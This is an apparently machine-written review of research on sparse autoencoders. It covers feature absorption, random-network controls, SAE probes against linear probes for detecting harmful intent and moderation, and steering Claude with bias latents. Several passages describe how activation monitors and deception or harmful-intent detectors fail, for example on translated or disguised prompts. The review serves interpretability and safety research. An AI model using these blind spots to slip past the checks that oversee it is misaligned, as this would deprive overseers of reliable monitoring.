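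Even the neurons' score probably reflects little real separation of country from continent. When the aim was to change only the country in the early layer, the mask copied 89 percent of the numbers, and the continent was right only 46 percent of the time. When the aim was to change only the continent, the mask copied 12 percent, and the continent was right 48 percent of the time. The country was nearly always right in both cases. Copying everything in the first case and nothing in the second would give roughly the same results, since some pairs of cities share a continent. OpenAI's SAE showed almost the same pattern.

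In the early layer, replacing the activation with a reconstruction from any of the three weaker SAEs destroyed much of the model's ability to recall facts about the cities, even before any edit. OpenAI's SAE reduced that ability by only about 5 percent. The weaker SAEs' low scores may therefore have more to do with poor reconstruction than with latents that mix the two facts.

### Feature absorption

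In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used Gemma 2 2B and the Gemma Scope SAEs to study an even simpler kind of knowledge, the first letter of a word. One SAE has a latent that seems to mean "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most tokens that begin with S, but not on "short", although the model can spell that word. A different latent for "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens fires instead.

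The "short" latent carries the missing information. Its direction contains only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, switching it off made no significant difference.

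Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and the sparsity penalty explains it, as it explained the "blue square" latent. One latent pointing between "starts with S" and "short" incurs a smaller penalty than two separate ones, so the SAE's training loss is lower if the "short" latent includes the S direction and the "starts with S" latent stays off for that word.

The SAE needed an additional latent for the blue squares because blue and square also occur separately, but it needs none here. The word "short" always starts with S, so the SAE doesn't need a latent that means only "short". It can reconstruct everything perfectly with two latents and incur a lower penalty than with the two a person would choose. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in this situation. They also showed it with artificial data that had four features. An SAE recovered all four when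 they occurred independently, but when one occurred only together with another, it absorbed the more general feature into the more specific one.

The same should happen whenever one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". To measure how common absorption was, Chanin and colleagues used a linear probe for each letter as the reference. They looked for words that the probe classified correctly but the letter's latents missed, then checked whether a single other latent carried the information. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some trained on Llama and Qwen models. It was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. Their count is probably too low, since it leaves out cases where several other latents carry the information together or the main latent fires only weakly.

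Changing the sparsity did not solve the problem. SAEs with a low L0 tended to have letter latents that were precise but missed many words, while those with a high L0 caught more words but had more false positives. No SAE matched the probe. The misses are hard to predict, which is worrying for anyone using a latent as an alarm. A latent for deception might fire on nearly every example a researcher tries but stay off for a kind of deception that has its own latent.

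### Models with random weights

Most concepts in a language model have no known correct answer to check an SAE against, so researchers usually rely on proxy metrics. A control can at least show whether a proxy metric responds to what the model has learned. Bricken and colleagues had found that SAE latents from a one-layer model were much less interpretable when the model's weights were shuffled. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on larger Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

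The researchers trained SAEs on the original models and on several random versions. In some versions, they replaced all the weights with random numbers of similar size. In others, they kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output) and randomized the other weights. They also used the models as they were before training. They scored 100 latents from each SAE by automated interpretation, using AUROC to measure the predictions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

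For the largest model, the AUROC scores for trained and random versions overlapped. Explained variance was often similar too. For the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding in a very small model. In a further control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so the activations had no consistent relation to the words. The scores then fell almost to chance, which shows that the test can detect when that relation is missing.

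Random networks may score well because text is sparse, in that most words and topics are absent from most sentences. Suppose a token enters the network as x = Dz, where z lists the feature values, most of them zero, and D holds the features' directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but leaves the same few features active. An SAE trained on the result can recover those features even though the network has computed nothing useful. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small simulations that random networks can make their inputs look sparser, and they left open which explanation matters more.

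Latents in random models tended to fire on only one or a few tokens in every layer, while those in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. A latent that fires only on the word "file" is easy to describe and predict, so it gets an interpretability score at least as high as a latent for sarcasm.

This may also be why random weights made so much difference in the board-game tests. The entry "Nf3" in a game transcript records that a knight moved to f3, but not whether it is still there twenty moves later. A model has to compute that from the later moves, which a network with random weights can't do.

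### Different random seeds

SAE training starts from random weights, which should matter little if the method finds the model's own features. In 2022, Conjecture proposed agreement between SAEs as a sign of success, but found little of it in a small language model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured agreement more carefully by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights.

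Each latent in one SAE was paired with a latent in the other to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, as measured by cosine (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7. In the SAEs for Pythia-160M, which had about 33,000 latents each, 42 percent of latents were shared. In those for Llama 3 8B, which had about 131,000 each, only 30 percent were.

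The main results are for TopK SAEs. Older designs trained with an L1 penalty agreed more, and earlier studies had found over 90 percent agreement on GPT-2 with smaller SAEs of this type. Longer training increased agreement and adding latents reduced it, so larger SAEs did not seem to be converging on one set of features.

Shared latents had better descriptions on average, but many unshared latents were readable too. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its closest available partner in the other SAE fired on fragments of words, often in foreign languages.

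One possible explanation is that the model has many more features than either SAE has latents, and each SAE finds a different selection, so both could be right but incomplete. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M to see whether more seeds would produce the missing matches. About 35 percent of an average SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that some would remain unmatched however many SAEs they added. This is some evidence against the explanation, though nine SAEs are few to extrapolate from. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

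### Recovering 3,200 artificial features

Korznikov and colleagues used both a test with known answers and a set of random controls. For the test, they used artificial data, as Conjecture had, but made the problem harder. Conjecture's data had twice as many features as dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, a ratio of 32, which is common for SAEs on real models. An average of 20 features were active at once. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true values, which nobody knows for a real model.

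In the simpler version, every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, with BatchTopK finding only 3 of the 3,200, yet they had an explained variance of about 0.67. (BatchTopK is like TopK but applies the limit on active latents across a batch of tokens, so that some tokens can use more than others. Matryoshka SAEs train nested sets of latents, so that the smaller sets have to reconstruct the activation on their own.)

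In the more realistic version, a few features were common and most were rare, with frequencies ranging from about 6 in 100 examples to 3 in a million. All four designs now had an explained variance of about 0.71, despite a large difference in how many features they recovered. TopK recovered 43 percent, and the other three recovered 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them among the most common.

Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in the test's 100 dimensions, compared with about 0.02 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B. With 20 features active at once, the artificial data therefore has more interference than random directions would have in the real model. TopK still scored almost perfectly in the simpler version, so the features were recoverable. The artificial features also occurred independently of one another, unlike real concepts. Korznikov and colleagues ran the same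 designs on a separate benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again recovered the features best.

### SAEs with random parts

For the controls, Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on real activations but prevented part of each one from learning. In one version, the latents' directions were random and fixed, so the SAE could learn only when to use them. In another, the encoder was random and fixed, which largely determined which inputs each latent fired on, and the SAE could learn only the thresholds and the directions. In a third, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

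The controls scored close to trained SAEs. On automated interpretation, where GPT-4o-mini wrote and tested the descriptions, the controls scored 0.87 and trained SAEs 0.90. On probing, where a classifier uses the single best latent for a concept, the controls scored 0.69 and trained SAEs 0.72. On editing facts about cities and similar subjects, the controls scored 0.73 and trained SAEs 0.72.

These figures are from the best control for each measure, and no single control did equally well on all of them. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

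| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions random and fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random and fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing depends mainly on when latents fire, which the encoder determines, and a random encoder lowered the probing score from 0.72 to 0.64. Editing depends heavily on the latents' directions, and fixing these at random lowered the editing score from 0.72 to 0.55. The baseline for both scores is about 0.5. Guessing gets this score on probing, and an edit that changes nothing gets it on editing because it leaves the other facts intact but fails on its target. Trained SAEs therefore did better than controls that randomized the part most important to the task, although a random encoder still scored well above guessing on probing.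 With nearly 74,000 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

The third control is the hardest to interpret. Korznikov and colleagues calculated that a random direction has practically no chance of starting within a cosine of 0.8 of any given feature, and they took this control's success as a sign that an SAE can score well without finding meaningful directions. But a latent could still move a long way towards a real feature under this limit. It can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction and also reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. When the researchers raised the limit to 0.95, which leaves room for a cosine of only about 0.31, editing fell to 0.68 and probing to 0.64, which are still high scores for such a tight constraint.

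Korznikov and colleagues also noticed that normal training seems to change the latents' directions little at first. One SAE reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5 percent of its training, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its latents were still close to their initial directions. Much of the reconstruction score may therefore come from learning to combine nearly random directions.

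The controls were repeated on a later layer of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B. There, even fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, so little can be concluded from the controls matching them. Across all the comparisons, trained SAEs had a statistically significant advantage over the controls in 30 of 30 for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, with three training runs each.

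Makelov and colleagues had already used a smaller version of this control in 2024. They trained SAEs on the sentences about Mary and John but kept the SAEs' directions frozen. These SAEs were much worse at editing names than normal SAEs trained on the same sentences, but about as good as normal SAEs trained on general web text, the kind researchers usually release.

### SAEBench

If explained variance and L0 are poor guides, another option is to score SAEs on many tasks. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) applies eight measures to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. The measures include reconstruction, automated interpretation, absorption, probing with a few latents, editing facts, and unlearning. Another test starts with a classifier that should identify people's professions but has also learned to rely on gender. The researchers switch off a few latents related to gender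 and check whether the classifier identifies professions more accurately.

SAEs with better proxy scores did not reliably do better on the other measures. Matryoshka SAEs were slightly worse than other designs at reconstruction for a given L0, but they did best on five of the eight measures, including absorption, editing and the professions test, and their lead grew with SAE size. Researchers who chose a design by the usual trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction would have rejected the one that best kept concepts apart.

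SAEBench mainly compares SAEs with one another. Karvonen and colleagues note that simpler methods beat SAEs on several of its tasks, which they kept for variety. The problem of random controls also affects part of SAEBench, since Korznikov and colleagues took their probing and editing tests from it. Korznikov and colleagues did not run the controls on absorption or the professions test, where the differences between SAE designs were clearest.

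Matryoshka SAEs did well on SAEBench, but they were among the three designs that found less than a tenth of the artificial features in the long-tailed test. Their nested structure may help only when concepts form hierarchies, as they do in language but did not in that test.

### Whether the SAEs or the metrics are at fault

Both groups behind the main random controls blame the metrics. Heap and colleagues first called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, then changed the title to one about metrics. They say SAEs may still capture something in trained models that random models lack. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

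If an SAE gets the same interpretability score on a trained model and a random one, that score alone can't show whether its latents reflect anything the trained model learned. The board-game tests are better evidence because their scores fell sharply when the model was random. This means the SAEs trained on real game-playing models had found real structure.

But flawed metrics can explain only part of the SAEs' poor results. In tests with known answers, which measure them more directly, the SAEs missed most of the artificial features, failed to detect that "short" starts with S, and rarely gave a chess piece on a given square its own latent. Absorption in particular results from the loss that the SAE is trained to minimise, not from measurement error, so more data or a better optimiser would not remove it.

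The controls also weaken some of the earlier evidence for SAEs. Readable latents can come from a random network or a partly random SAE, so finding thousands of them is not enough to show that the method has found the model's own concepts. That claim also needs results that random controls fail to reproduce, such as the board reconstructions or the more abstract latents in later layers of trained models.

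## Classifying text: latents against linear probes

A latent is useful as a detector if it sorts texts more accurately than the standard method, a linear probe on the raw activation, even if it doesn't match one of the model's own concepts. Anyone with labelled texts can test this, and several groups did so from late 2024.

Few researchers expected latents to outperform linear probes when clean labels are plentiful. An SAE loses some information when it computes its latents from the activation, so a probe on the full activation has more information to use. Latents were expected to help in harder conditions, such as when labels are scarce. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, so a linear probe has 3,584 weights to set. With only 100 labelled texts, some choice of weights will almost always classify them perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect score on the training texts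 is therefore weak evidence that the probe will work on new ones. If an SAE already has a latent for the right concept, the researcher only has to find it and set a threshold.

*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things a probe can learn. Noise is a pattern specific to the training examples, and it stops being a problem with enough data. A spurious correlation holds for all data from the same source but fails elsewhere, so more data from that source doesn't help. The true signal holds everywhere. The Google DeepMind team hoped that a probe limited to a few clean concepts would be less likely to pick up spurious correlations.

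Researchers usually build such a probe, called an SAE probe, by averaging each latent's activation over the positive examples and over the negative ones, then keeping the k latents whose averages differ most. They then train a classifier with one weight for each of these latents.

### Anthropic's biology classifiers

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (October 2024), Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to tell harmful prompts about biological weapons from harmless ones. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on several other synthetic sets and one they called "human". They used one SAE for a small 18-layer model and another, with a million latents, for Claude 3 Sonnet. The training data for both SAEs included extra biology text. They asked readers to treat the results as preliminary.

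A prompt has many tokens, but a classifier needs a single list of numbers. The team tried using only the last token, and also max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest strength anywhere in the prompt. On the synthetic sets, SAE probes with max-pooling did about as well as probes on raw activations, or slightly better. On the "human" set, probes on raw activations from Sonnet did slightly better than probes on latents.

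The team suspected that max-pooling made the SAE probes overfit to the synthetic prompts, because it gives the classifier about 100 times as many active latents per prompt. If so, the setting that produced the advantage was also furthest from the original idea of relying on a few clean concepts.

Latents had their largest advantage on prompts that the team had translated into other languages or encoded in formats such as base64. On these prompts, the SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.90 for the raw-activation probe. In one example, the raw-activation probe changed its answer when a harmless question about pneumonia was written in text-message shorthand, while the SAE probe still classified it correctly.

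Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained a classifier on only the SAE's reconstruction error, the part of the activation that its reconstruction misses. It performed about as well as classifiers trained on the latents or the full activation. They did not investigate why, but suggested that shrinkage from the L1 penalty leaves traces of every latent's direction in the error. If the error alone is enough to do the task, success with the latents is weak evidence that they have isolated the right concept.

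The team called raw activations a strong baseline, which might be preferable where accuracy matters most. They also suggested that learned, attention-based pooling might improve both methods.

### A test on 113 datasets

Because results on one subject can't show how often SAE probes help, Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets, each made up of texts labeled with the answer to a yes-or-no question. Some questions are easy to state, such as whether an athlete plays basketball, and others are hard even for people to answer, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B and its Gemma Scope SAEs.

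The researchers designed the comparison to imitate someone who needs a classifier and will use whatever works. They first tried five methods on the raw activations: logistic regression (the usual linear probe), logistic regression after principal component analysis, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees, and small neural networks. They picked the method with the best AUROC on validation data and scored it on separate test data. They then repeated the process with SAE probes added to the options, and measured the SAE probes' contribution as the change in the test score.

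This procedure guards against mistaking chance for a real advantage. Among many SAE probes, a few will score well on the test data by luck, and choosing the best probe after seeing the test scores could select one of them.

With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets. The average test score fell slightly, so the SAE probes' good validation scores did not reliably predict good test scores.

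The researchers then made the conditions harder in four ways:

- **Scarce data:** they reduced the training set to as few as two examples.
- **Imbalance:** they varied the share of positive examples from 5 to 95 percent.
- **Wrong labels:** they flipped up to half of the training labels.
- **Shifted data:** they tested the probes on a different kind of text from the training examples.

SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain at any level of data scarcity, class imbalance or label error. At some settings the selection procedure chose them on up to 40 datasets, but with very few examples several methods often had perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAEs. For wrong labels and shifted data, the validation set did not resemble the test set, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression instead. On the shifted datasets, the SAE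 probe often generalised worse.

They used layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which may have favoured the baselines, since some concepts might have had cleaner latents in another layer. They also chose which SAEs to use partly by looking at test scores, which gave SAE probes a slight advantage. They repeated the tests of scarcity, imbalance and label error on Llama 3.1 8B and again found no overall gain from SAE probes, though these did well on a few individual datasets.

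The settings that worked best for SAE probes also went against the original idea. SAEs with a higher L0, which are less sparse, made better probes, and on almost every dataset the score kept rising as probes used more latents. If a few latents captured each concept cleanly, adding more should have made little difference.

Newer SAEs hardly changed the result. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs on Gemma 2 2B, from the original October 2023 design to the Matryoshka SAEs of December 2024. Scores rose slightly with later designs, but the increase was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the variation in the data. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) reports a similar result for a more recent design, which beat earlier SAEs clearly on SAEBench's probing test but only marginally on the 113 datasets.

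### Pooling over tokens

These experiments gave each probe only the last token of the text, as most probing studies do. Anthropic's SAE probes had done best with max-pooling, so Kantamneni and colleagues also tried it on a random sample of 60 datasets.

SAE probes limited to the last token beat the baselines on 2.2 percent of datasets. With max-pooling across the whole text, that figure rose to 19.6 percent, but the baselines still used only the last token.

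Max-pooling the raw activations would not make the comparison fair. A latent is usually zero, so its maximum shows whether its concept appeared anywhere in the text. But each number in a raw activation mixes many concepts, and its maximum may come from any of them. The researchers found that max-pooling raw activations worked poorly.

They built a better baseline, which learns which tokens to pay attention to. For a text of T tokens, its output is

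a₁(x₁·v) + a₂(x₂·v) + … + a_T(x_T·v)

Here x₁ is the activation at the first token, and x₁·v is the score an ordinary linear probe with weights v would give it. The shares a₁ to a_T are positive and add up to 1. A second learned vector, q, determines them, so that tokens with a larger x·q get a larger share. Suppose an ordinary probe would score the three tokens of a text −1, 3 and 0, and their shares are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The pooled score is 2.3, because the informative middle token gets the largest share, whereas a probe on the last token alone would give 0.

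When the researchers allowed both sides to choose between pooled and last-token probes, the SAE probes' win rate fell from 19.6 to 8.7 percent, a difference of about half a dozen of the 60 datasets. So max-pooling may give latents a real advantage on a few datasets, but more than half of the apparent gain came from the weak baseline.

Other researchers had also reported that SAE probes beat baselines on safety-related datasets. Their probes used max-pooling and reduced each latent to on or off. Kantamneni and colleagues note that those baselines used a single token. When they reduced the latents to on or off themselves, their pooled SAE probes got worse. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and agree that the choice of baseline matters. They add that it may not explain the whole disagreement, because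 the studies also differed in their data, classifiers and methods of selecting latents.

### The "living room" latent

One of the datasets consists of English sentences labeled by whether they contain the phrase "living room". Gemma Scope has a latent that seems ideal for this task. A language model described it as "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments". On the English sentences, this latent alone had an AUROC of 0.99.

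Kantamneni and colleagues created a shifted version of the dataset by translating the sentences into French. The latent's AUROC fell to 0.64, not far above guessing. They then had GPT-4o translate the phrase itself into 15 languages. The latent fired most strongly on the English phrase and not at all on the French one.

The description fits the English examples well but doesn't indicate that the latent would miss French ones. Other latents do work across languages, such as Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge latent. Someone choosing a latent by its description can't tell whether it will do so without testing it.

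The researchers also considered whether the SAE probes did poorly on shifted data because they relied on some irrelevant latents. For three datasets, they took a probe with eight latents, had OpenAI's o1 model rank the latents by how relevant their descriptions were, and removed the least relevant ones. Keeping only the top latent raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for a test of logical entailment. On the third dataset, which asks whether a historical figure was a politician, all eight latents seemed necessary.

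These gains are small compared with the fall from 0.99 to 0.64. The ranking was also unreliable, since the latent that o1 put last, supposedly about laboratory equipment, did slightly better on the French sentences than the living-room latent. The main problem seems to be that the relevant latents fail on the new text.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that latents did better than raw activations on translated prompts, but the tasks were very different. The living-room task depends on one phrase, while a harmful question about biology contains many related concepts. A probe that combines the latents for those concepts can still succeed if some of them work across languages.

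### Detecting harmful intent

In a March 2025 post, DeepMind researchers reported training probes for a task with an obvious use in safety, detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They tested the probes on types of prompt that were not in the training data. The post also announced that the team was giving SAE research a lower priority.

The probes used activations from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training prompts included harmful requests disguised to get the model to comply, which counted as harmful even if the model would answer them. The training set also included harmless requests that contained alarming text, such as asking how many words were in a harmful passage. The out-of-distribution test had 3,850 prompts from other collections, with held-out disguises and new kinds of harmless request, such as asking for synonyms. A probe that had only learned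 to detect dangerous vocabulary or a familiar disguise would misclassify many of these prompts.

A linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution prompts. Smith and colleagues were surprised that a method requiring so little compute did so well on a seemingly complex task.

The best single latent could not separate even the training examples properly. Probes with about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. The team had instead expected any advantage for SAEs to appear when the data changed.

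The team worried that the SAEs had an unfair disadvantage. Gemma Scope's chat SAEs had been trained on the chat model's activations for ordinary text formatted as user prompts, with none of the model's replies. Training the SAEs further on real chat data closed about half of the gap, and training new SAEs entirely on chat data worked about as well. Resetting some latents before the extra training, or including the probe's own prompts in it, made no clear difference.

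They also fitted a linear probe to the SAE's whole reconstruction. With the original SAE, this probe scored 0.002 below the ordinary linear probe on familiar test prompts and 0.048 below it on out-of-distribution ones. Fine-tuning the SAE reduced the out-of-distribution gap to 0.039. A fall in AUROC from 0.999 to 0.951 means putting about 49 in every thousand pairs of harmful and harmless prompts in the wrong order, instead of one. Because the probe could draw on every latent at once, this loss can't come from using too few. The SAE had discarded information that hardly mattered on familiar prompts but did matter on new ones.

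The experiment is a limited comparison. The baseline scored 0.999, so an SAE probe could do little better than match it. The team had also used latents to find and remove formatting clues from the training data, which probably helped the linear probe too. The test covered only one concept in one model, though Smith and colleagues point out that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had also recently found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deception.

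### Whether a perfect SAE would win

After seeing the results, Smith and colleagues were less sure that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on new kinds of data. They had assumed that harmful intent was a simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence, but it may not be, because what counts as harmful depends partly on the people who write the rules and label the examples.

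A linear probe can be the better detector even when the SAE is perfect. Suppose a policy covers 200 kinds of harm, with exceptions for fiction and news. A perfect SAE might have a separate latent for each kind, but a probe limited to 20 latents would miss most of the policy. A linear probe can use a single direction that overlaps with all 200.

A perfect SAE would also have latents for spurious clues. If all the harmless training prompts are questions and none of the harmful ones are, a question-mark latent separates the two groups perfectly. A method that selects latents by how well they separate the training examples would not exclude it.

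The team's other possible explanations are flaws in current SAEs. The latents may blur the relevant concepts together, or some of those concepts may have no latent at all. Better training might fix either problem. The team guessed that several of these explanations were partly right.

In a discussion of the post, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks argued that even if SAEs broke activations down perfectly, sparse probes might not generalise much better than ordinary ones. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts. A negative result would then be evidence against this use of interpretability in general, not against SAEs in particular.

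One of the DeepMind researchers replied that people need to detect harmful intent, so there is less practical reason to use a tool that fails at it, whatever the cause. He would have been content with an SAE probe that performed almost as well as the linear probe. The size of the gap suggested to him that the SAE had not found the right concepts, or that the model did not represent harmful intent as a single concept.

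This disagreement is partly about which question matters. Someone choosing a detector today can use the probe without knowing why it does better. But for someone deciding whether to keep improving SAEs, it matters a great deal whether the latents are flawed or whether it was wrong to expect good latents to beat probes.

Data with known features can help with the second question, because the labels match the true features exactly, so a vague human concept can't explain a gap between probes and SAEs. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) compares the two on synthetic activations. Linear probes trained to detect the 4,096 most common features had an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88.

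An SAE's encoder uses weighted sums, as linear probes do, so in principle it could have learned weights as good as theirs, but its training did not produce them. The probes had the true labels for well over a million examples and the SAE had none, so the comparison doesn't test how the two methods perform when labels are scarce or misleading. But it does show that the latents were noticeably imperfect detectors of the features.

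Marks thought a fairer test of interpretability would let a person read the descriptions of latents and decide which ones a classifier may use. The small experiment with o1's rankings automated this and helped only a little. Another participant in the discussion proposed predicting the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request. Latents might do better on that test, where the right answer would depend on how the model represents harm instead of how the labellers define it.

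### Moderation at OpenAI

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, April 2025) reported a more favourable result. Tillman and Mossing trained an SAE with about 512,000 latents on activations from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model, and used it to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions and positive film reviews.

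Max-pooled SAE probes generally did better than linear probes on the last token's raw activation, except on film reviews when labels were scarce. The researchers think the last token already holds most of the information about a review's sentiment, so pooling mainly adds noise. An SAE probe on the last token alone did better in that case.

Tillman and Mossing also tested a simple alternative, which they call prompted probing. They add a question after the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and apply a linear probe to the activation at the end of the question. The question leads the model to gather the relevant information in one place. Prompted probing needed the fewest labelled examples and generalised well. It requires extra computation for every passage, whereas an ordinary probe or an SAE probe can reuse activations the model has already computed. They therefore recommend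 SAE probes when plenty of training data is available but extra computation at the time of use is not.

Their results fit those of Kantamneni and colleagues better than the recommendation suggests. The advantage of SAE probes again depended on pooling, and they did not try the attention-pooled baseline that had previously removed much of that advantage. SAE probes also generalised worse than last-token probes in two of four tests on shifted data. Like the living-room latent, SAE probes did poorly when trained on English passages and tested on other languages. The researchers also reported anecdotally that a much smaller model fine-tuned for moderation matched or slightly exceeded their best methods on harassment and violence.

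### SAE probes in production

The strongest practical case for SAE probes is in Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025). Goodfire, a company that builds products from interpretability research, worked with Rakuten, a large Japanese technology company. They needed to detect names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in English and Japanese messages to Rakuten's AI agents, so that Rakuten could filter them out. They could not train on customers' real personal data, so they had to train the detector on synthetic messages and then use it on real ones.

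Goodfire ran the messages through Llama 3.1 8B and trained classifiers to label each token. On real messages, the SAE probes found more of the personal data than probes on raw activations. They also beat attention probes, even though the team tried several versions of the attention probes with many settings. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes, in what Goodfire calls the first known use of SAEs by a business to screen a language model's inputs or outputs.

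The result surprised the team, because earlier work had pointed to the opposite result. They suggested that the change from synthetic to real messages might be larger than the shifts in other studies. Their SAE was also relatively small for the model, with eight latents for each number in the activation instead of the more usual 32, which they expected to reduce the splitting of concepts into narrower latents. They labelled individual tokens, while the earlier studies classified whole prompts. Much of the text was also in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 does not officially support. On English-only data from the training distribution, the raw-activation probes did better.

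A fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, found as many items as the SAE probes when a match had to be exact, and more when covering half of an item was enough. Goodfire argues that probes still have an advantage when a company's needs change, because the company can add a new probe without retraining the model or disturbing existing probes. It also reports that its probe cost 10 to 500 times less than prompting large language models with similar accuracy. Both arguments also apply to probes on raw activations.

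This is a company's account of its own product, and the messages are private, so outsiders can't rerun the comparison. Goodfire's general view also seems more mixed. The notes to Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* (2026), a podcast interview with two Goodfire employees, list personal data among the tasks on which SAE latents sometimes do worse than raw activations.

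Google has added activation probes to production versions of Gemini, its main family of models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Smith and colleagues had suggested a similar use in 2025, when they found that their baseline linear probe was accurate enough, and used little enough compute, to monitor models for unsafe behaviour.

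## Steering: latents against prompting and fine-tuning

Steering changes the activation that a detector only reads, so the result depends on what the model's later layers do with the change. A latent can fire reliably on a concept without having a direction that makes the model write about it. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration showed that some latents do have such a direction, but did not show whether asking the model to talk about the bridge would have worked as well.

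### Adding and clamping

Researchers steer with a latent in two main ways. Both use its decoder direction d, the highest strength m that it reaches in ordinary text, and a steering factor s that the researcher chooses. The first way adds the same amount to the activation x at every token:

x′ = x + s·m·d

The second, called clamping, holds the latent's strength at s·m whatever the text. If the latent's strength would otherwise have been z, and the researcher leaves everything else in the activation alone, the result is

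x′ = x + (s·m − z)·d

Suppose m is 10, s is 2, and the latent has strength 3 on the current token. Adding m times s raises the strength by 20, to 23, while clamping raises it by only 17, to 20. The two edits are identical on a token where the latent is off. A negative s pushes the model away from the concept.

Stronger steering makes the concept more prominent but also damages the output. Language models typically rescale each activation to a standard length before the next computation uses it. If a researcher adds a vector of length 300 at right angles to an activation of length 100, the total length is about 316. Rescaling then shrinks everything the activation originally held, including what the user asked, to about a third of the size it would have had without steering. Later layers also receive a combination that ordinary text never produces, so they weren't trained to handle it.

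### Steering and social bias

In October 2024, five months after the bridge demonstration, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* used standard tests to measure the effects of steering. The team steered Claude 3 Sonnet with each of 29 latents related to social bias and politics from the model's 34-million-latent SAE, at factors from −20 to 20.

Steering between −5 and 5 had little effect on accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but accuracy fell sharply beyond that range. The range was about the same for all 29 latents, which surprised the team. *Steering Language Model Refusal* (2024), a study of another model, reported a similar trade-off between steering and performance.

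Durmus and colleagues (2024) give an example of the damage in their *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"*. They asked Claude to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and" while steering with a latent described as "gender bias awareness". Without steering, Claude offered several endings, some with "she" and one with "he". At a steering factor of 5, it gave one ending with "she" and added a comment about women in nursing. At 12, it ignored the sentence and rambled about the shortage of men in elementary teaching.

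Within the safe range, many latents changed the model's answers in the expected direction. Moving a latent for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. But it also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a latent about immigrants taking jobs raised that share by only 3.9 points. The "gender bias awareness" latent increased the model's measured gender bias by 10 percent and its age bias by 13 percent, although it doesn't necessarily activate on text about age.

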